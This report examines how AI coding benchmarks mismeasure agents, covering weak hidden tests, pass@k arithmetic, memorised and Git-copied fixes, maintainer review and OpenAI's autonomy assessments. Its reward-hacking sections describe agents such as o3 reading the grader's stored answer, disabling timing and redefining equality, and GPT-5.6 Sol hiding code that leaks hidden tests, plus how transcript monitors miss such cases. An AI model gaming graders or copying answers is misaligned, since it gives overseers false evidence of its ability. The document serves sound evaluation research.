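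Researchers can look for these gaps by deliberately breaking a correct solution. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, took the human-written fix for each SWE-bench Verified task and made small changes to its behaviour, such as making a condition always false. If the altered fix still passed all the hidden tests, they had found something the tests didn't check. This happened on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). They then had a model write new tests that the human-written fix passed and the altered one failed.

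The 77% measures how often a gap exists. To measure how often agents' mistakes go undetected because of such gaps, Li and colleagues ran the new tests on submissions from ten leading agents. Each agent's score fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. In one case, the issue required changing a Django function that formats text for web pages. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, reads that text, so it needed a matching change. An agent changed only the first function and passed because the original tests never ran the second.

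Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a similar method and got larger drops for the same agents.

| Agent | Original score | With tests from Li and colleagues | With tests from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
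| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

The two sets of new tests give different estimates of the size of the problem and rank different agents first. Either set may miss errors, and new tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required details specific to the human repair. After correction, the new tests rejected 19.8% of the submissions that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The rejection rate was 15.2% when those 53 tasks kept only their original tests.

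It isn't always clear whether a stricter test is fair. One Django task was to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The human repair converts the password to text first. Twenty-five submissions left out this step and still passed, because the original tests used only text passwords. Yu and colleagues added a test with other types. A numeric password would make those submissions fail in real use, which is a good reason to reject them. But Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might have called the new test too wide.

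Published rates of false passes also depend on which submissions the researchers count. *UTBoost* (2025), which describes an earlier system for adding tests, reported that 92 of 584 passing submissions (15.7%) on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. When Yu and colleagues applied that system's tests to their own, much larger collection, they rejected only 105 of 11,041 submissions (about 1%).

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. The strengthened tests from Yu and colleagues lowered scores by 16.5 points on average on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, even though the original scores on SWE-Bench Pro were far lower.

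### How grading errors change with more attempts

The effect of a grading error depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *r* the chance that the tests reject a correct solution, and *a* the chance that they accept a wrong one. If these chances are the same for every attempt and the attempts are independent, the measured success rate on the task is:

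*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Measured pass@k is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, while the true value is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table applies both formulas to three invented tasks.

| Task | True pass@1 | Measured pass@1 | Measured pass@10 | Measured pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never solves it, but 2% of attempts are false passes | 0% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| The model is right 80% of the time, but only 5% of its right answers use a function name that the tests require | 80% | 4% | 34% | 98% |
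| The model is right 80% of the time, but no solution can pass the tests | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the first task, the model is no closer to a correct solution after 100 attempts than after one, but each attempt gives incorrect code another chance to pass the tests. If 50 tasks in a 500-task benchmark were like this, they would add only 0.2 points to pass@1 but 8.7 points to pass@100. A rate of false passes that barely affects pass@1 can therefore account for much of the gain from many attempts.

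On the second task, extra attempts give the model more guesses at the name. Measured pass@100 is close to the true value only because the model eventually writes `get_annotation` or something equally arbitrary. The rise from 4% to 98% doesn't measure whether retries help the model solve the actual problem, which it usually solves on the first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues considered false fails a smaller problem for repeated sampling, because a system can keep sampling until the tests accept a correct solution. They left open whether tests that reject every correct solution, as on the third task, occur in practice. Hu and colleagues have since found an example in SciCode, a problem whose reference answer no method could reproduce, and dropped it from the benchmark.

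Weaker models produced more false passes in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, so a large *k* could make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is.

The effects on pass^k are the reverse. If an agent solves a task every time but the grader wrongly rejects 5% of its solutions at random, its measured pass^10 is 60% instead of 100%. Occasional false passes hardly affect pass^k, since a model that passes by luck 2% of the time will almost never do so ten times in a row.

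More runs can reveal that an agent sometimes passes by luck, but they can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. An agent that always forgets to convert the password to text would pass the original tests on every run, so its pass@1, pass@k and pass^k on that task would all be 100% even though every solution is wrong. Only better tests or a person reading the code can reveal the mistake.

### Checking the tests before trusting a score

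An evaluator can start with checks that need no judgement. Vrdoljak and colleagues grade the reference solution, the unchanged code and a change that only adds a comment. They accept a task only if the reference gets full marks and the other two get zero on every criterion. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original program ever fails or that a dummy program can pass.

Running the grader with different versions of the same software can also catch false fails. Hu and colleagues graded every solution with two versions of the numerical libraries and accepted it if it passed with either. This recovered 7 to 9 of the 287 subproblems for each model.

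The next step is to write solutions whose correct grade is already known. Vrdoljak and colleagues wrote alternative correct solutions for 35 tasks, lazy or empty ones for 42, and cheating ones, such as solutions that edit the tests, for 30. An alternative correct solution is the best protection against tests like pylint's, because the reference solution always uses the names the tests expect. Li and colleagues automated a similar check by renaming variables and rearranging code in the human-written repair without changing what it does, then dropped any new test that failed on one of these versions.

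Someone also has to compare the task description with the tests and list every name, format or behaviour that the tests require but the description doesn't mention. In OpenAI's July audit, the engineers formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. Several people should review each task. Where OpenAI's agents assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in only 74% of cases.

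The evaluator should choose the tasks for this review at random, including tasks that models usually solve, because a review of failures alone will miss most false passes. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 5 of 50 randomly chosen tasks are faulty, the true share of faulty tasks in a large benchmark could plausibly be from 3% to 22%.

Reviewers can correct pass@1 by checking a random sample of graded attempts. Suppose a model's measured score is 60%, and the reviewers find that 15% of the passing attempts are wrong and 10% of the failing ones are right. The corrected score is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 55%. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so a small correction doesn't prove that the tests are good.

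One false pass is enough for pass@k to count a task as solved, so the evaluator should read the passing submissions on tasks where very few attempts passed. If a model passed a task twice in 100 attempts, those two submissions determine whether the task counts as solved at pass@100, and reading them takes little time.

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard come with an "audit trail", which would include the results of the review, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a separate score on the cleaner subset of tasks, if there is one. The evaluator should also publish the verdict on each task. Otherwise, a company could quietly discard the faulty tasks its own model failed and keep the ones it passed.

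## Checking whether a passing solution does the task

An agent can pass sound tests without doing the task. It may have remembered the human-written fix from training, copied it from the project's files or tampered with the grader. It may also have written code that passes the tests but that the project's programmers would reject. To detect these cases, evaluators have to examine how the agent reached its answer and read the code it submitted.

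### Remembered answers

SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, which AI developers also use to train models. A model may therefore have seen the human-written fix before it is tested, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, human-written fix and tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. All three models could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

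Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. Gemini 3 Flash got only a task ID (a project name and a number) and produced the task description and the repair, including the line numbers. It could not have worked those out from the ID. GPT-5.2 got part of an issue's title and produced the two-line check that the repair had added, but a good programmer might have guessed that check. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it word for word, but the human repair had deleted those lines. They were already in the public code of Astropy, an astronomy library, so the model may have memorised the old code but not the repair.

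OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, and a model that can reproduce a fix when asked for it may not use it during a test. But the company found evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks that were in their training data.

Repeated runs don't expose memorization, because a model that has memorized a fix can produce it every time and look reliable, even if it might not have fixed the bug without having seen it before. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new tasks and keeping them private. If they publish the tasks, they can password-protect the files or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

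### Answers copied from the project's history

An agent doesn't need to remember a repair if it can look it up. Most software projects use Git, a program that stores every saved change, or commit. The containers for SWE-Bench Pro held each repository's full Git history, including the human repair. An agent could list all the commits with one command and display the repair with another. In the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), Zheng and colleagues report that some models went to the right commit almost without exploring the code.

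ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used the history in more than 12% of the runs reviewed by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Most models never used it. A summary of a Datacurve talk by AI Engineer (2026) gives higher rates, 25% for Opus 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.7, with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. The talk's figures include failed attempts to find the repair, which may explain the difference. The summary does not give the number of runs.

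Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found much more copying by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The only source used here is a second-hand account, the software vendor Hyrax's blog post *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026). Cursor's researcher Naman Jain went through 731 transcripts (full records of runs) and found that the model had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successes, sometimes through web searches. When Cursor deleted the Git history and cut off internet access, the model's score fell by 14 points.

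The problem looks larger when measured by the 63% of passing solutions that were copied than by the 14-point drop in the score. If the model had originally passed 70% of the tasks, copied fixes would account for 44 points of its score. It lost only 14 points without them, so it could apparently solve about two thirds of those tasks by itself. Closing the loophole and rerunning the test, as Cursor did, measures the model's ability better than counting every copied fix as a failure, which would underestimate it, or ignoring the copying, which would overestimate it.

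In mid-June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change raised GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Copying is probably not the whole explanation, since SWE-Bench Pro also had many faulty tasks. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the copying and faulty tasks make it hard to say how much of that progress was real.

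The agents were not necessarily behaving badly, since a programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug should normally use it. But a benchmark is supposed to predict how agents will handle new bugs, which have no fix to find. CAIS warns that agents with unrestricted command-line access can search the Git history and the web unless the evaluator prevents it. An evaluator can delete all commits made after the task's starting point, and either block the internet or allow only the sites the task requires.

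### Exploited graders and unfinished work

Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting the grader or the test environment. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the running grader for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated for comparison, and returned it. The program also switched off a step that the grader needed to measure running time, so the program looked almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 redefined "equal" so that the grader's comparison of its output with the correct answer always succeeded.

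METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its collections of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. METR's researchers suggest that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program there, though the tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different.

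o3 often seemed able to identify its own cheating. After it had planned the graphics processor exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. Even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it had paid to do its tasks, although they earned more for higher scores.

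More recent agents still try to get around graders on long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 20 projects that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler. Each combination attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. A language model read every transcript and rated how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as reading a solution file, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work designed to bypass the grader.

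None of those 132 submissions passed. Before accepting a task, the researchers had an agent look for ways to cheat on it, and they revised the task if the agent found one. They also restricted network access on some tasks and checked submissions for signs of tampering. An exploit that left no trace would still have counted as an honest pass, so the audit can't rule out successful cheating. The researchers therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

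GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 0.5%. But in Datacurve's review of SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.7 was among the models that looked for the human-written repair most often, and GPT models never did. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model with a clean record on one benchmark will behave the same way on another.

An agent can also pass without finishing the task, even if it doesn't cheat. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini describes runs that passed the automatic grader with major parts of the task missing. A search for tampering would not flag such runs, so someone has to compare each result with the task description, part by part.

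Agents are poor at checking whether their own solutions do the task. Desai and colleagues examined 526 failed runs where the agent was at fault and found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of them. The graders caught those mistakes, but some of the same unfinished work could have passed the weaker tests of a real project.

### Reviewing transcripts and rescoring runs

Nobody can carefully read thousands of transcripts that may each record hours of work, so evaluators use automatic methods to find suspicious runs, and people then work out what happened in them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organisation's current process. METR runs each agent six times per task. Language models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacking, and staff flag further runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary.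 The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in about a day.

Automatic methods of detecting reward hacking miss cases. In its 2025 work, METR compared two of them on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One looked for unusually high scores, and the other had a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, the transcript reader found two more, and the score check found one more, so neither found all five. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, a standard estimate from the overlap would put the total at six (3 × 4 ÷ 2), including one case that both missed, but with so few cases this is only a rough guess.

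Many tasks record only a pass or a fail, so an exploit gets the same score as an honest solution. Examining the model's private reasoning can help distinguish them. METR wrote a program to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR's staff read the 15 most suspicious results and confirmed that the program had identified them correctly. They also received ten of the remaining results, chosen at random, which is too few to show how many cases the program missed.

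Reviewers also need a definition of cheating, ideally before they see the results. On one METR task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to some contest problems, wrongly assuming that the answers were stored nearby. METR counted these runs as reward hacking but acknowledged that it was unclear whether the agents had really cheated.

Once the reviewers have identified the runs with exploits, they can count them as failures or successes, or discard them. The choice may change the overall percentage only slightly but have a large effect on the percentage for the hardest tasks. In this invented example, 20 of the 100 runs are on the longest tasks.

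| How exploits count | All 100 runs: 50 honest passes, 10 exploits, 40 failures | 20 runs on the longest tasks: 1 honest pass, 9 exploits, 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 50% | 5% |
| As successes | 60% | 50% |
| Discarded | 56% | 9% |

Something like this happened when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR estimated its time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which it would succeed half the time:

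| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. The estimate that discards the cheating runs has such a wide interval because it has no data for several of the long tasks that affect it most. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

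In an AI-generated news article, Smith reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.4, which METR preliminarily estimated at about 5.7 hours when exploits counted as failures and 13 hours when they counted as successes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update from November, describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

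Evaluators who want to know whether an agent did the work should count exploits as failures, because a user who needed a fast program and got one that copies the grader's answer has nothing useful. But this rule can underestimate the agent's ability. An agent that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible, as Opus 4.8 apparently did on many SWE-Bench Pro tasks. To find the limits of an agent's ability, evaluators should close the loophole and repeat those runs, and also publish the original scores under both rules.

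### Passing code that maintainers would reject

A transcript can show that an agent worked honestly, but not whether anyone would want the result. In a study of this question published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

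The changes included 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR added 31 that had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. These covered 27 tasks, and METR found an acceptable change for only one of them, so in its main analysis it assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes. The projects had already accepted all of these, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%. The decision evidently depends partly on opinion, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

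After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks but produced an acceptable change on only about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

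The baseline is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR left the baseline's uncertainty out of the calculation. The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have accepted some of the old human changes because they recognised them, which would make the baseline too high and the reported gap too large. The gap would still be large under any of these assumptions.

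The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. They rejected some changes for poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue properly, so they should not have passed. Many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that did not do what the issue asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

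The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each change was to being acceptable. When METR repeated the analysis and counted every change above 80% as accepted, the models' scores were still about half their test scores, so strict standards for the finishing touches don't explain the gap.

METR does not claim that the models are fundamentally unable to write acceptable code, because the agents had one chance to submit a change, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study covers a single benchmark and scaffold, and its newest model is now more than a year old. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. They were also told to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

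The lack of feedback is less of a limitation for an agent working unsupervised, because nobody would comment on its work in real use either. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Acceptance rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR used only the models that had been the best available at their release. The study therefore can't show whether the gap has grown or narrowed since.

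Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is a newer benchmark designed to measure acceptability directly. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote weighted grading criteria for correctness and design. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. The criteria can require an agent to reuse the project's existing code, follow its conventions and write tests that would catch real bugs, which METR had told its maintainers to ignore.

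The prompts are deliberately incomplete. A prompt might describe a bug in one part of a program when a related part has the same bug, and the agent is supposed to find and fix both. OpenAI's reviewers might have called such tests too wide, but Cognition grades only unstated requirements that it believes an agent could infer from the instructions and the code. This is closer to real work, where people rarely write down everything they want, but it makes the score depend on Cognition's judgement of what is obvious.

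Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. Each score is an average that includes partial credit, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the model's changes. The new criteria and larger tasks widened the gap between the best and worst of the eight models that Cognition compares, from 10.7 points in the previous version to 27.8.

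Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people define good code and in the message that agents still need improvement. The models at the top of its ranking come from other companies, which is mildly reassuring. The choice of criteria is harder for outsiders to judge. In METR's study, experienced maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so another group of developers might well have written different criteria and got different scores.

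## Interview questions and other coding tests in OpenAI's autonomy assessments

A safety assessment can combine several tests, each with its own scoring rule. In the o3-mini system card of January 2025, OpenAI used six sets of tasks to assess what it called model autonomy, which included the ability to acquire resources without human help and to speed up AI research. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium rather than High because the model did poorly on tests of real machine learning research.

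### Six tests and their scoring rules

| Test | Number of tasks | Scoring rule | Result for o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview questions, multiple choice | 97 | Most common of 32 answers (cons@32) | Level with o1 |
| Interview questions, coding | 18 | pass@1 | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 477 | pass@1, averaged over several tries | 61% with internal tools, 39% in Agentless |
| Agentic tasks, such as setting up a server | Not stated | Average score per task, reported as pass@1 | No main task fully completed |
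| MLE-bench | 75 | At least a bronze medal, in one attempt or in any of ten | Behind o1-preview, which reached 37% with ten attempts |
| OpenAI's own code changes | Not stated | All hidden tests pass | 0% |

The interview questions come from the question bank OpenAI uses to hire research engineers. MLE-bench uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a given dataset. In the last test, an agent has to reproduce changes that OpenAI employees made to the company's own code.

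On MLE-bench, an agent had 24 hours per attempt, and up to 100 hours in some experiments. With ten attempts at each competition, the older model o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, more than 10 percentage points ahead of o3-mini. With fewer attempts, o1-preview and o1 did about equally well, so an evaluator using only pass@1 would have seen no clear difference between them.

The card also labels some results pass@10 that must be ordinary success rates. In a test of web tasks for biologists, OpenAI ran each model ten times per task and reported rates such as 10% and 20%, but a single success in ten runs would make pass@10 on that task 100%.

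### Why retries are fairer in the interviews

OpenAI says it uses pass@1 as its main score on SWE-bench Verified because, unlike in the interview questions, it does not treat the unit tests (short programs that each check one part of the code) as information given to the model. Like a programmer repairing real software, the model has to write the repair without knowing which tests will be used to check it.

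The interview problems include their tests, so retrying until a program passes is part of the task. Suppose a model solves a problem on 60% of its attempts. If it can run the tests, it will have a passing program to submit within four attempts 97% of the time. On a SWE-bench task with the same success rate, four attempts are just as likely to include a correct patch, but the agent has no test of the new behaviour with which to identify it. A patch picked at random from the four still has a 60% chance of being correct.

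By this argument, pass@k is a fair score for the interviews but misleading for SWE-bench. It is also too generous on MLE-bench, where attempts earn medals based on their scores on hidden data. An agent can set aside some of its training data to estimate which attempt is best, but the estimate may be wrong.

The interview score in the card is also pass@1. The card does not specify whether the model could run the tests during an attempt. If it could, the 92% may include answers that the model corrected several times within one attempt.

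Showing a model the tests makes retries fair only if the tests check the whole task. Otherwise, the model could write a program that handles only the inputs used in the tests.

### What a score on 18 problems can show

Answering 16 of the 18 coding problems correctly would give a score of 88.9%, and answering 17 would give 94.4%, so the reported 92% is presumably an average over more than one attempt per problem.

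OpenAI calculates its 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the recorded attempts at each problem and recalculates the score. The spread of these scores gives the interval. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web research agent tested on the same interview questions, notes that this method leaves out the error from the choice of problems.

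With only 18 problems, an interval that measures only variation between samples can be much too narrow. A model that always passed 17 of them and always failed the other would score 94.4% with an interval of zero width, because every sample would give the same result. If the result on each problem never changes between attempts, a score of 92% on 18 problems is compatible with a true success rate of about 71% to 98% on similar interview questions in general. That range would be somewhat narrower if results do change and the evaluator averages over many attempts.

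### Interviews compared with real code changes

OpenAI tests models on its own code by giving an agent the codebase from before an employee's change, along with a description of the change. The agent edits the files, and hidden tests grade the result. o3-mini solved 92% of the interview problems but none of these tasks, so it might seem unable to do real coding work.

OpenAI's explanation makes that doubtful. The company suspected the model had followed instructions poorly and was confused about how to call its tools. It often tried to use a "bash" tool (for typing commands) that did not exist, instead of the Python tool it had. It kept doing so despite several examples in the prompt and feedback that the format was wrong. The long conversations that resulted probably hurt its performance further.

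Other results support this explanation. o3-mini scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified with internal tools, which shows that it could repair real software when its scaffold suited it. Older models also did better than o3-mini on the test based on OpenAI's code changes.

In a safety assessment, a score that is too low can be as harmful as one that is too high. OpenAI cited weak research results as its reason for not rating o3-mini High, but a 0% caused by a tool format is poor evidence that the model lacked research skills. The same model might do much better in a scaffold that accepted its tool calls. A bootstrap would not reveal the problem, because resampling only failures always gives 0%. OpenAI warns that its intervals can be too narrow near 0% or 100%, and that all its results are lower bounds on what a model could do with better scaffolding.

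In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 had reproduced 44% of the code changes and o4-mini 39%. It said both models were better at following instructions and using tools. OpenAI had also corrected the grading of some tasks, but this does not explain the rise because it applied the same correction to o3-mini. o3's result probably reflects both better programming and an agent that could now operate its tools, but the score does not show how much each contributed.

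o3 and o4-mini both had near-perfect scores on the interview coding problems, and OpenAI wrote that the test seemed to be "saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Yet both models failed more than half of the code changes. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published AI research from scratch, o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%, although o3 had done better on the code changes.

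### The case for and against interview questions

Interview questions are quick to run. A program can grade 18 short solutions quickly, while a single MLE-bench attempt can take a day of computing. The questions are also tied to a standard that OpenAI applies to people, which makes the score easier to interpret than most benchmark results. A low score would be fairly good early evidence against autonomy, provided the model understood the format, because a model that fails hour-long problems is unlikely to manage a month-long project that includes many of them.

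A high score is much weaker evidence, because it does not establish that a model can do longer work. OpenAI pointed out in January, and again in April, that the interview questions test tasks of about an hour, whereas real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

The difference in length could matter a lot. Suppose a month's work consists of 160 steps of an hour each, every step must succeed, and nobody goes back to correct a mistake. An agent that succeeds at each step 92% of the time would finish about once in 600,000 tries. Even at 99% per step, it would finish only 20% of the time. The odds are better in real projects because a capable agent can notice a mistake and repair it, but an hour-long question with tests attached doesn't measure whether it does so.

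Coding interviews can work for hiring people but fail as tests of models, because models have different combinations of strengths and weaknesses from people. An employer can infer a good deal from an interview because people who solve hard programming problems usually have more basic skills as well, such as using the tools they have. o3-mini solved 92% of the interview problems and then kept calling a tool that did not exist.

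Contamination is another risk, because job candidates may post the questions online. OpenAI concludes in the deep research card that evaluators testing a model that can browse the web need problems whose solutions are not on the public internet.

Interview questions were a reasonable first filter while models were still failing them, but they never provided much evidence that a model could work alone. Once scores were near 100%, the questions also could not show which model was better.

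### What replaced the interviews

By November 2025, OpenAI had dropped the interview questions from its assessments. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers a model built for long coding jobs, lists five tests of AI self-improvement, the category that had replaced model autonomy. OpenAI had changed or dropped all five by the end of July 2026.

| Test | Task | Scoring rule | What happened next |
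|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Paid freelance programming jobs | pass@1, hidden tests | Absent from the GPT-5.2-Codex card |
| PaperBench-10 | Reproducing ten AI research papers | Partial credit, reported as pass@1 | Absent from the GPT-5.4 Thinking card |
| MLE-bench-30 | 30 Kaggle competitions | Bronze medal or better, pass@1 or pass@n | Revised in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's own code changes | Reproducing employees' changes | All hidden tests pass | Gave way to the similar Monorepo-Bench, which was near saturation by July 2026 |
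| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day | pass@1 | Dropped in July 2026 |

The cards show most of these scores in charts, and their text gives only rankings. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat the company's earlier models on the first four tests and made gains on the fifth. OpenAI reports in the next card that GPT-5.2-Codex set a record on PaperBench-10 and tied with GPT-5.2-Thinking on the code changes, but did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the Kaggle competitions. Each of the 30 Kaggle competitions is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences there may be due to luck.

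OpenAI concluded that neither model had High capability, which it defined as matching a capable mid-career research engineer. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated that conclusion and reported that the best score so far on OpenAI-Proof Q&A was 8.33%, by GPT-5.2-Codex. That equals one and two-thirds of the 20 problems, so if each answer either passed or failed, the score must be an average over at least three attempts per problem, for example five successes in 60 attempts.

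OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later said that some of the problems in this test were impossible to solve under the test conditions, but not how many. If half were impossible, a score of 8.33% on all the problems would be 16.7% on the solvable ones. That is still low, but OpenAI had used the uncorrected results as part of its evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking was below the High threshold. The fault in the test made the model look less capable, and therefore safer, as with o3-mini's 0%.

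### Scoring rules in the newest assessments

The GPT-5.6 card introduced five tests, and OpenAI used them again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Test | What the agent does | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds and fixes real bugs from OpenAI's research | Share of 41 bugs |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correct results, then speed compared with a baseline |
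| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Trains a basic model to do better on a benchmark | Share of the gap to a finished version of the model that it closes |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves 72 machine learning problems | Percentile among strong reference solutions |

A percentage means something different in almost every row. On NanoGPT, the score is the percentage by which a solution reduces the baseline training time. The best human solution trains the model in 27.62% of that time and so scores 72.38%, while 100% would require training it in no time. On PostTrainBench Lite, the score is the share of the gap between the starting model and its finished version that the agent closes. If the starting model scores 40 on a benchmark and the finished version scores 70, an agent that raises the score to 55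 gets 50%. The score becomes zero if a second model judges that the agent cheated, for instance by training on the test questions.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, which is 32 of 41 bugs. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the score is compatible with a true success rate of about 63% to 88% on similar bugs. The card's description of the test does not give the number of attempts per bug. The original bugs took experienced researchers hours to days to solve, so these tasks are closer to real research than the interview questions, but most are still far shorter than a month.

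MLE-Bench Revised goes against the principle behind the SWE-bench rule by letting agents submit up to three times and see their score on the test data after each submission. OpenAI uses a system with extra computing power to produce solutions that do well on the hidden test data, then ranks the agent's solution by percentile against these rather than against human competitors' solutions. This score can't be compared with o1-preview's 37%, which was the share of competitions in which the model would have won a medal.

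### Different rules for cybersecurity

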